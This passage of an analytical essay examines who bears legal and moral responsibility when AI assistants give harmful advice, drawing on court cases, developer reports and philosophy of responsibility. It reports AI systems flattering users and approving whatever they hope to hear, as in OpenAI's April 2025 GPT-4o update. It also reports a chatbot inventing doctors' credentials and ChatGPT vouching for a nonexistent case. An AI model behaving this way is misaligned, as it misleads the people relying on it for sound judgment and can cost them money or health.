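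The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood Air Canada to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website. Air Canada had not explained why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

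The ruling has received more attention than its legal weight justifies. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada had produced little evidence and had not supplied the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so a better-prepared company might have done better. The airline was also the authority on its own fares. No company has that authority on whether a new shop will succeed, so a shop owner has more reason than an airline passenger to seek a second opinion.

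Air Canada said it would comply with the decision. The decision binds no court elsewhere, a point Jones Walker makes about the United States. In October 2026, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha found no reported South African case on chatbots, but thought courts there might well reason in the same way (*An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*).

A German court has since considered the argument in more depth. Google's autocomplete had been suggesting a search for the publisher Verlagshaus24 together with the German word for a scam. That search produced an AI Overview, one of the summaries Google shows above its search results, which began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. On 28 May, Munich Regional Court I (2026) held that the overview was Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure, it connected the publisher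 with companies that none of the linked pages connected it with, and only Google could influence the system that produced it.

Google replied that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but held that the chance to disprove a statement by further research does not generally excuse whoever made it. It compared users with people who read only a newspaper's front page. The overview made sense on its own and gave no sign that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to look further. The court added that an overview would be much less useful if people had to check every link, and the same is true of an assistant sold as a business adviser.

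PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) explains that the court treated the claim about dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects strongly, but prohibited it because it rested mainly on the invented connection. An endorsement such as "The lease is sound" is also an opinion. It would be easier to challenge if the assistant had based it on a right to leave early that the lease did not contain than if the assistant had only been optimistic about sales.

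The Munich case was about reputation, and the court ordered Google to stop making the claims. It awarded nothing to users who had believed them, and such an order does not require proof of carelessness. The ruling is provisional, and Google announced in June that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026).

The shop owner's position is closer to a case that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm decided two weeks earlier. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and has published the judgment. A beauty clinic's chatbot had wrongly told an enquirer that the clinic's two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The clinic argued that patients know AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' accurate profiles. The judges found no evidence that people are so cautious with chatbots. They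 thought that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the clinic would not have installed a chatbot if it had expected patients to distrust it.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) finds the Hamm ruling consistent with *Moffatt*. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that the Hamm ruling is not final, because the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) lists related rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg and concludes that German courts are converging, although they rely on different statutes. The claimant in the Frankfurt case lost because the AI summary was not false.

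### What the deployer can control

The clinic also argued that it could not control its chatbot. It said that a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on text from the clinic's website, which contained no false claims about the doctors, and that nobody could trace how the chatbot produced its answers. The court was not persuaded, because the clinic had easily fixed the problem after the complaint. The clinic had the chatbot instructed to answer neutrally when asked about specialists, and added a filter that blocked that word. The judges held that it could have done so before launch, since patients were obviously going to ask about the doctors' qualifications.

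A deployer that rents its model from a laboratory still makes many choices of its own. In the lease case, the investigator would ask about these:

- The purpose for which the firm sold the assistant, and whether its advertisements matched what the assistant could do.
- The standing instructions it gave the model, such as whether to encourage customers or to look for weaknesses in their plans.
- The sources it supplied, including the owner's books and any records of other customers.
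- The warnings it gave, where they appeared, and whether they described the assistant's actual faults.
- The topics it ruled out. It could have let the assistant explain a lease but not approve one.
- The point at which the assistant had to refer a customer to a person, for example any commitment above $50,000.
- The training it gave its sales and support staff, who may have told customers that the assistant could replace an accountant.

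A company can make most of these choices without access to the model's internals. Sycophancy is harder to fix than a false job title, however, because no filter can block a "yes" only when it is undeserved. An instruction to be critical may help, or it may make the assistant object to everything, and the firm has to run something like the replay test to find out. The Hamm judges also left open whether a company is responsible for a wrong answer that a user provoked with a leading question. If the Federal Court of Justice takes up that point, its answer will matter a great deal for users who make clear what they hope to hear. There is a good case for holding the company responsible when the leading question is an ordinary one, because many customers will ask whether their plan makes sense in the hope of hearing that it does, and a careful firm can foresee this as easily as the clinic could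 foresee questions about its doctors.

### Whether the assistant is the firm's agent

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, propose a simpler rule: "AI agents are agents of the person or organization that deploys them." A company is responsible for the mistakes of writers it hires and for contracts its representatives sign, so it should also be responsible for an AI system doing the same work. Otherwise, they argue, companies could escape liability by replacing people with software. They accept that some AI services might then become too expensive to offer. Baker Botts describes a law-review article by Noam Kolt that also bases its rules for governing AI agents on agency law.

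Taken literally, the proposal conflicts with existing law, which requires an agent to be a person. The American *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. In England, the Taskforce maintains in its final statement that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI tool, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* explains. Courts can often reach the same result by treating the tool's words as the company's own, as the tribunal did in *Moffatt*.

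The two routes lead to different results when a careful firm's assistant gives a terrible answer. Suppose the software firm tested its assistant thoroughly, but the assistant still approved a lease that no competent adviser would have approved. If a human employee had done this, the firm would have to pay for the employee's negligence, however well it had trained that person. Because the assistant is a tool, an owner who sues in negligence must show that the firm itself was careless, and the firm holds most of the evidence. Under the agency rule, she would not have to show this. The firm would still pay only for answers that fall below the standard of a competent person in the job, as an employer does, and not for every answer that turns out wrong.

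The main objection is that deployers cannot inspect the model. A small software firm does not know what data the laboratory used to train the model, cannot retrain it, and may find that an update has changed its behaviour overnight. Employers cannot inspect an employee's mind either, but they can question the employee, who has a career to protect and usually some sense of the limits of their own knowledge. The comparison with employees therefore supports the agency argument less than it first appears to.

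The objection is strongest as a defence against blame, because a firm that tested its assistant carefully and could not have discovered a hidden fault does not deserve criticism for it. It is a much weaker reason for leaving the loss with the customer, who knows even less about the model than the firm does. The firm chose the supplier, earned money from the service, and could have bought insurance or negotiated for the laboratory to cover such losses. Small firms may have little bargaining power, but that is a reason to let them recover money from the laboratory afterwards, an issue that some statutes on dividing fault address.

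### The employer's double position

An employer that gives its staff an AI assistant has two kinds of responsibility. Suppose a consultant uses an assistant provided by their consultancy to review a client's lease. The assistant approves the lease, the consultant passes this on without reading the document, and the client loses money. The consultancy normally has to pay for the consultant's carelessness because it employs them. It is also responsible for its own choices in deploying the assistant. If it picked an untested tool or left its consultants too little time to check the answers, it was at fault even if the consultant did everything the time allowed.

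The client may not care which of these applies, since the money comes from the same company. The difference matters to the consultant, because the first treats the consultant as the wrongdoer and the second may show that careful work was impossible. In *Lister v. Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords allowed an English employer to recover from a careless driver the damages it had paid for his mistake. Insurers later agreed not to pursue most such claims, but employees can still lose their jobs. An employer that investigates such an incident is also judging its own decisions about the tool, so it has a reason to find that the employee should have checked. Someone from outside the company should examine the workload, the training and the choice of assistant.

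A company that offers an AI assistant is still responsible for it after buying it from someone else. In March the UK's Competition and Markets Authority told businesses, in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions just as they are for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The guidance concerns consumers, and the shop owner was not one. Some organisations also have duties that they cannot pass on to anyone. Clyde & Co give the example of NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in England and still owe their patients proper care when they use AI.

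A company can be the employer without being the deployer when its staff use an assistant it never approved. If the consultant had pasted the lease into a personal chatbot account, the consultancy would not have been the deployer, but it could still have to pay the client for the consultant's carelessness. The investigator should then find out why the consultant used a personal account. A company that bans every assistant but sets targets that nobody can meet without one makes secret use likely, and it will have no record of what its staff asked.

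## Judging the company that built the model

The laboratory that trained the model may never have heard of the accounting software or the shop owner. But if its model tends to approve whatever users want, every product built on it starts with that fault. The investigator asks what the laboratory knew, or should have known, about this tendency and what it could have done before releasing the model.

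### Why models agree too readily

Developers train assistants partly on human approval. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer, and the developer trains a second model to predict those choices. The developer then adjusts the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people like being agreed with, the assistant learns to agree. Sharma, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI laboratory Anthropic, found evidence of this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). All five assistants they tested were sycophantic, and an answer's match with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of whether people preferred it.

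In a July 2026 report quoted by Stanford Law School, a United Nations scientific panel on AI describes sycophancy as a means "to prolong interactions and create emotional attachment". A laboratory that chose flattery to keep customers talking has wronged them deliberately, while one whose model learned to flatter from people's ratings was at most careless. Ordinary training can produce sycophancy unintentionally, so a model's sycophancy does not prove that the laboratory intended it. An investigator would need internal evidence, such as a memo showing that the laboratory had noticed the problem and left it in place because it increased use of the product.

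### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the most detailed public account of such a failure. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

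The update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone. One trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision. Users' approval was a particularly poor check because giving it too much weight had helped make the model sycophantic.

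OpenAI could have foreseen the sycophancy problem but had no test for it. Sharma and colleagues had published their findings 18 months earlier, and OpenAI's own published rules for its models had prohibited sycophancy since February.

OpenAI deserves credit for withdrawing the update within days and publishing an account of its mistakes. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared the account to a good engineering report on a service failure. The account is OpenAI's own version of events, but admissions that harm the company making them are usually credible. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

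The faulty version was live for only a few days, so the episode is weak evidence about an endorsement given in another month. An investigator would have to examine that endorsement with the replay test. The episode is much stronger evidence of what developers knew afterwards. Since May 2025, no large laboratory could plausibly claim not to know that training on users' approval can make a model sycophantic, or that its usual tests might miss this.

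### What developers publish about sycophancy

Large developers now measure sycophancy and publish some of the results. In the technical report on GPT-5 (August 2025), OpenAI gave GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. In samples of real conversations, GPT-5 was sycophantic 69% less often than the latest GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its newest models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than one it had released that August. When Anthropic had the new models take over conversations in which older ones had already gone wrong, they corrected course in only 10% to 37% of cases, depending on the model. A good score on fresh questions may therefore not carry over to a long conversation.

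These figures would not settle the lease case. Each company chooses its own questions and scoring, so a buyer can't compare scores between companies. A low sycophancy score also doesn't show how often a model approves unsound plans.

Georgetown Law (2025) makes similar complaints about OpenAI's published figures on its replies to users in mental distress. OpenAI did not describe its method in detail or commit to regular updates, and it warned that later figures might not be comparable. Georgetown wants developers to publish sycophancy results before each release, allow independent audits, and recall a product if they can't control the problem. It also wants them to document who authorised each release. That record would help an investigator more than another score, because it would help show who accepted the risk and what they knew at the time.

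### Two legal routes

Someone harmed by a sycophantic model could argue that the laboratory was careless or that its product was defective. In a negligence claim, a court would examine the laboratory's conduct, such as the tests it ran and the warnings it received. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o launch would be useful evidence. But the law on careless advice, known as negligent misstatement, fits the software firm much better than the laboratory, which did not know the shop owner or her plans.

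In product liability cases, courts judge the product, and for some kinds of defect a manufacturer is liable even if it took every care. Under the American *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm and the product is not reasonably safe without it. In California, a claimant can also prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

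It is uncertain whether an assistant's answer counts as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate poisonous mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that product liability did not cover the ideas in a book. It said aviation charts, which courts had treated as products, were different because they were like a compass. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product claims over a chatbot proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

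A claimant should therefore challenge the model's tendency to tell customers what they hope to hear, rather than a single answer. An answer such as "The lease is sound" resembles a statement in a book, while the tendency is more like a fault in a compass that points whichever way its owner is walking. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) recommends the same approach because making companies liable for each answer could turn every conversation into a lawsuit, whereas a ruling on whether the developer had adequate controls would apply to all its users.

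### What a safer design would be

*Designed to Cross* proposed that an assistant should refuse outright to give legal conclusions about a user's own case. The same author's later post on sycophancy is more cautious about refusal, because refusing too early would also block explanations needed by people who can't afford a lawyer. It suggests adding friction gradually. When the assistant is about to recommend an action or draft something for signature, it would slow down, ask for missing facts and raise the counterarguments. If the user mentioned a deadline or a lawyer already on the case, it would stop and refer them to a lawyer. For the shop owner, a five-year commitment could trigger questions about her recent sales and her right to leave early.

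*Designed to Cross* also argues that a reasonable alternative design has existed since 2012, when its author first described the principle. That claim is too strong, because describing a safeguard is much easier than building one that works in a general chatbot. The earlier version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored is better evidence of a safer alternative to the April 2025 update.

A fair comparison of designs has to count every user, including those the existing design serves well. In the earlier invented figures, 60 of every 100 leases are sound, a sound lease earns $150,000 on average, and an unsound one loses $50,000. Suppose for simplicity that every owner follows the assistant's advice.

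| Design (invented figures) | Sound leases approved | Unsound leases approved | Owners' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 57 of 60 | 32 of 40 | $6.95 million |
| Less sycophantic model | 54 of 60 | 16 of 40 | $7.30 million |
| Very cautious model | 45 of 60 | 8 of 40 | $6.35 million |

The less sycophantic model is a better product than the existing one. The very cautious model prevents the most bad leases, but it leaves owners worse off overall because its advice leads them to turn down so many good ones. A claimant who proposed the very cautious model as the safer alternative should therefore lose.

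### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

The dispute over Graciela Dela Torre's settlement is the best-known attempt to make a developer pay for an endorsement. The following account comes from the complaint Nippon Life (2026) filed in a Chicago federal court on 4 March, so it gives only one side.

Dela Torre had disability insurance with Nippon through her employer. In 2019 she filed a claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. Nippon paid until November 2021, when it decided she was no longer disabled. She sued, and they settled in January 2024. Nippon paid her, she gave up all claims connected with the policy, and the court dismissed the case permanently.

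A year later she told her lawyer, Kevin Probst, that she thought the settlement rested on errors and missing documents. He disagreed and said the case was closed. She uploaded his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT answered that it invalidated her feelings, dismissed her perspective and amounted to gaslighting.

She dismissed her lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to undo the settlement. On 22 January 2025 she filed a motion to reopen the case. Nippon alleges that ChatGPT drafted the motion. In it, she argued, among other things, that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. Another 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements followed. In February the judge refused to reopen the case, finding that her second thoughts were not a valid reason to do so.

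By then she had started a second lawsuit, against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it. Nippon lists 44 motions and similar filings in that lawsuit, and 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof. One filing cited a case that does not exist, *Carr v. Gateway*. When asked about it, ChatGPT said it knew the case and summarized it.

Nippon wants $300,000 for its costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants the court to bar OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. It accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract, helping Dela Torre abuse the court process, and practising law without a licence. It has not claimed negligence or a defective product.

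OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the suit. "ChatGPT is not a lawyer and it does not practice law," OpenAI wrote in its motion, as quoted by Evans (2026) in *OpenAI Cracks Murky AI Mystery*. OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that whether her arguments were appropriate was a question about her own actions, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks Nippon should direct its complaint at the people who misuse ChatGPT.

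OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a helpful aid to justice and also as a mere predictor of words that can't know or intend anything. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses the company of wanting it both ways, but the two descriptions are compatible, because a calculator is also helpful without intending anything. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT can't know or intend anything is a good answer to the claim that ChatGPT itself knowingly encouraged a breach of contract, but it would be a poor answer to a claim of negligence or defective design, because toolmakers have to take reasonable care in making their tools.

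Nippon's reply, as Kalish describes it, moves in that direction by arguing that OpenAI is responsible for its tool under product liability law. Nippon also alleges that OpenAI knew about the chats because it monitors them, but automatic monitoring of millions of conversations is weak evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew of this settlement. Product liability seldom covers financial loss alone, and Nippon's loss was money spent on legal fees. *Designed to Cross* does not address this difficulty.

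The two sides may also dispute what a change in OpenAI's rules proves. Nippon's complaint dates the ban on tailored legal advice to 29 October 2025, which matches the date on OpenAI's published policy and falls after most of the filings the complaint lists. *Designed to Cross* dates the ban to October 2024, before Dela Torre first asked about the letter. It treats the change as an admission that OpenAI had recognised the risk, but American courts generally don't accept later safety measures as proof of an earlier fault, because doing so would discourage companies from making dangerous products safer.

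The case was still pending when Kalish wrote about it on 9 October. According to Stanford's later post, OpenAI could obey the order Nippon wants only by redesigning ChatGPT, and a judge would have to specify which answers ChatGPT must refuse.

### A claim for bodily injury

A lawsuit over health advice avoids the problem of financial loss. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment before he suffered a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

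Winters, a Florida pastor who is suing OpenAI, says he consulted GPT-4o for months about dizziness and unstable blood pressure (Quartz, 2026). He alleges that it told him to stay at home and rest in a recliner, and that he would need professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes. According to *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI* (Small, 2026), ChatGPT eventually stopped recommending a doctor and told him that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail." He went into hospital in July 2025. His claims include negligence, according to Engadget's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT health advice that almost killed a pastor*. An OpenAI spokesperson told MDLinx that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care (*Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him*).

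Even if these allegations are true, they may not show sycophancy. A change from "see a doctor" to reassurance could mean that the model was telling Winters what he hoped to hear, or that it misjudged new symptoms. The full conversations would help show which. Winters would also have to prove that he would have seen a doctor sooner without the advice, and that earlier treatment would have prevented the harm.

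### Why the law treats lost money differently

Courts have long been reluctant to award damages for financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage. In *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1973), an English contractor carelessly cut the power cable to a steelworks. The factory's owner recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on it, but not the £1,767 in profit on metal it would have melted while the power was off. American product liability law has a similar limit, which the Supreme Court applied in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986) to ships' turbines that had damaged only themselves.

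The EU's new Product Liability Directive has the same limit. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants don't have to prove that the company was careless. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Models already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, but a substantial update can bring them under the new one.

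Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data. They can't claim for property used only for work, or for data used for professional purposes. Companies can't claim under the directive, and according to its preamble, purely financial loss does not trigger liability.

The preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product, which could be a problem even for someone in Winters's position. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. It is still unclear whether bad advice from a chatbot is a software fault or just wrong information.

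The shop owner lost $200,000, but the assistant's answer did not injure her or damage her property. She would therefore probably recover nothing from the laboratory through product liability, even if she proved that the model was sycophantic and that this was a design defect. She would have to rely on negligent misstatement or contract, and she has a much better case on both against the software firm. If the same model had reassured her about chest pains and she had suffered a heart attack, a product claim would at least be possible.

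One reason for the limit is that financial losses can spread without end. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), the American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned against exposing auditors to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Another reason is that businesses can divide financial risks by contract, but it is weaker here because the owner had no contract with the laboratory and no chance to negotiate one. Neither reason affects blame, because a laboratory that knowingly released a sycophantic model behaved equally badly whether the next user lost money or fell ill.

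Regulators may be able to act where a customer can't. Stanford's later post cites a policy statement that the US Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026. The Commission argued that a company can deceive consumers if it secretly steers a model's answers towards goals they did not ask for. The statement does not mention sycophancy, and the post presents the connection as its own inference. The Commission's argument would apply better to a laboratory that rewarded flattery to keep people talking than to one that failed to notice flattery as a side effect of training.

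### Terms of use

According to RTÉ, OpenAI argues that users agree not to rely on ChatGPT as a substitute for professional advice. In the terms it published for individual users in December 2024, OpenAI also told them to check answers for accuracy before using them. OpenAI capped its liability in those terms at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater, so someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240.

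Such terms bind people only if they agreed to them. American courts usually enforce terms that a user accepted by clicking a button next to a clear notice. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a court refused to enforce terms that people would have seen only by scrolling down past the download button. Even when a user has accepted the terms, British law doesn't let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and the new EU directive doesn't let companies contract out of the liability it imposes. *Designed to Cross* argues that a disclaimer can't make up for a dangerous design. That is broadly right about bodily injury, but courts are much more willing to enforce limits on liability for financial loss.

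Being sued by a ChatGPT user did not bind Nippon to OpenAI's terms, so those terms can't bar its claim. The shop owner accepted the software firm's terms, which may or may not also protect the laboratory. The firm is bound by whatever it agreed with the laboratory. OpenAI's January 2024 policies, for example, barred businesses that built on its models from giving tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. If the software firm had broken a rule like that, much of the blame would move from the laboratory to the firm. Less would move if the laboratory knew its customers ignored the rule and kept charging them.

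An instruction to verify answers is also less useful for endorsements than for facts. A lawyer can look up whether a case exists, but the shop owner had nowhere to look up whether the lease was sound and would have had to pay another adviser to assess it again.

### Uses that nobody can vet

A laboratory can fairly point out that people use the same model to write code, plan meals and judge leases, and that no laboratory can test every use. It also doesn't see the owner's books or choose the firm's instructions. American product law offers some support for this position, because the supplier of a sound component is generally not liable when another company builds a defective product with it. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI makes the related argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable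 For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

This defence also benefits the public. If laboratories had to pay for every decision that went wrong, they might stop their models from giving advice, and people who can't afford a lawyer or an accountant would lose the most. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment suggests that such advice is valuable, since even a somewhat sycophantic assistant reduced people's errors.

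Sycophancy can affect many uses of a model. A laboratory can test whether its model's verdict changes with the user's hopes on questions from many fields, without expertise in subjects such as shop leases. It also knows that people want advice. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues classified about 29% of conversations as seeking practical guidance, a category that includes tutoring and how-to advice. The laboratory can also spread the cost of a repair across all its users. If testing and retraining cost $5 million and the model had 100 million users (both figures are invented), the repair would cost five cents per user.

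The defence works best for mistakes that depend on a particular use, such as misreading an unusual clause in the owner's lease, and badly for a general tendency that the laboratory could have measured. A laboratory that tested for sycophancy, reduced it as far as it reasonably could and told its customers how much remained has a good answer to most criticism. If the laboratory had told the software firm that the model approved 80% of unsound plans, and the firm had advertised a business adviser anyway, the firm would deserve most of the companies' blame. The laboratory would deserve most of it if it had known that figure and kept it from the firm, even though the owner could probably not make the laboratory pay.

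## Dividing responsibility into shares

The parties' shares of the $200,000 loss must add up to the full amount, so raising one party's share lowers another's. The shop owner bears whatever she does not recover from a company. Blame, however, has no fixed total. If two people commit a robbery together, each can deserve as much blame as a lone robber would. An investigator can therefore blame the laboratory heavily without excusing the software firm.

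### Many hands and the responsibility gap

When many people contribute to a bad result, it can be hard to find anyone who deserves the blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials. In the lease case, the people involved include those whose ratings taught the model to agree, the engineers who released it, the manager who wrote the firm's standing instructions and the marketers who called the assistant a business adviser. Each could truthfully say that their part was small. Thompson argued for judging individuals by what they did and knew, rather than blaming whoever was in charge or the organisation as a whole. An investigator assigning blame inside a company has to do the same.

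Some philosophers think AI makes this worse. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that people can't predict or control machines that learn, and so can't fairly be blamed for what the machines do, a problem known as the *responsibility gap*. He thought we must either give up such machines or give up on holding anyone responsible for them. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons that choose their own targets. If one killed civilians, he argued, it would be unfair to blame the programmers or the commanding officer, and nobody could punish the weapon, because it can't suffer. He concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

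Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that there are at least four gaps:

- A gap in culpability, when everyone involved has a legitimate excuse because nobody could reasonably have predicted or avoided the harm.
- A gap in moral accountability, when people can't explain their own conduct to each other. Their example is a doctor who can't give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI.
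- A gap in public accountability, when a public body can't explain its decisions to citizens.
- A gap in active responsibility, when the people who design or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

They do not think dividing the problem makes it disappear. They criticise "fatalists" such as Matthias and Sparrow for treating the gap as new and intractable, and "deflationists" for dismissing it as a false problem. They point out that bureaucracies and companies created gaps in culpability long before AI did. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is itself defective and needs to be split into two more precise ones.

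The gap in culpability is usually narrow for an endorsement like the one the owner received. Nobody at the laboratory could have predicted this particular "yes", but the laboratory could have measured the model's general tendency to agree, and the firm could have tested for it. A real gap would remain if the laboratory had measured and disclosed the tendency, the firm had tested its assistant and warned customers, the owner had paid for a review, and all of them had still missed the flaw in the lease. In that case nobody deserves blame, and an investigator should say so. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that such gaps leave victims without compensation and give people less reason to be careful. Insurance can compensate victims even when nobody is at fault. The weaker incentive is a less serious problem here, because the parties are blameless only because they were careful.

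### Whether the assistant itself can deserve blame

Being angry with a car for breaking down is plainly a mistake. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2022) discusses whether being angry with an AI system is also a mistake.

The best argument for blaming the assistant is that it can respond to reasons. It can work out that the rent is too high for the owner's sales, explain why that matters and correct itself when someone points out an omission. Suppose a replay test found that it rejected the lease when asked neutrally and approved it when the owner sounded hopeful. That would mean it was able to judge the lease correctly but didn't, which is often why we blame human advisers. The assistant may have no feelings, but companies have none of their own either, and many people think companies can deserve blame.

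However, blame is a response to somebody's ill will or indifference, not just a record of poor performance, and it assumes that the person can understand the complaint and care about it. There is no good evidence that today's assistants care in this way. The assistant also did not choose the training that made it agreeable. A human adviser secretly conditioned to agree with every client would have an excellent excuse. The comparison with companies is weak too, because a company has directors and staff who can feel ashamed, pay compensation and change its policies.

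The case against blaming today's assistants seems stronger than the case for it, although a future system with lasting memories and its own aims might change that. The companies' responsibility is the same either way. An employer who carelessly hires a dishonest adviser is no less careless because the adviser is also to blame, and the same would be true of a firm that deployed a blameworthy assistant.

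### The adviser and the person who acts

Philosophers and criminal lawyers call contributing to someone else's wrong *complicity*. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that a helper's blame depends on how bad the wrong was, how much the helper contributed, how freely and knowingly they did so, and how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. An adviser therefore usually deserves less blame than the person who acts, but someone who plans a fraud and talks a frightened junior employee into carrying it out may deserve more.

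It also matters whether the adviser started the plan or encouraged one that already existed. In German criminal law, a person who talks somebody into a crime faces the same range of sentences as the perpetrator. A person who only helps faces a lower range, and helping can include strengthening the perpetrator's existing resolve. American federal law treats anyone who aids, counsels or induces a crime as a principal. The German approach fits endorsements better, because a user who asks an assistant to approve a plan has normally thought of it already.

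By these standards, ChatGPT contributed more to Krafton's breach of contract than an endorsement, because it wrote a strategy that Changhan Kim then used. But OpenAI did not know about the dispute and did not want the studio's founders dismissed, so it bears little or no blame as an accomplice. Richard Yoon, the head of strategy, is much more plausibly an accomplice, because he received the plan and helped carry it out. American courts treat companies that serve the general public similarly. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely because the group behind it used their ordinary services.

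Complicity is a poor guide to the lease case, because an owner who signs a bad lease does not wrong anybody else. If there was a wrong, the companies did it to her by giving her careless advice or by building a model that gave it. They can't reduce their share by arguing that advisers are generally less to blame than the people who act on their advice. If her decision had also cost a business partner money, the partner could ask how to divide the blame between her and the companies that encouraged her.

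### A measure of how critical each contribution was

When several people approve a plan, each can argue that their own approval made no difference because the others would have been enough. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, two computer scientists, devised a measure that helps with this argument. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a factor's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome as:

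1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this factor. A factor that did not cause the outcome scores 0.

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result. If five had voted the other way, the count would have been 6–5, and any one of the remaining six could have reversed it. So k is 5, and each of the 11 voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the actual count was 6–5, k is 0 for each of the six voters in the majority, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The five who voted for the loser have a degree of 0.

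In the lease case, suppose the accountant also approved the plan, and the owner would have stopped only if both the accountant and the assistant had objected. The decision would depend on the assistant only after one other change, to the accountant's approval. The assistant's "yes" therefore scores 1/2, and so does the accountant's. If either objection alone would have stopped her, each "yes" scores 1. If nothing could have stopped her, each scores 0.

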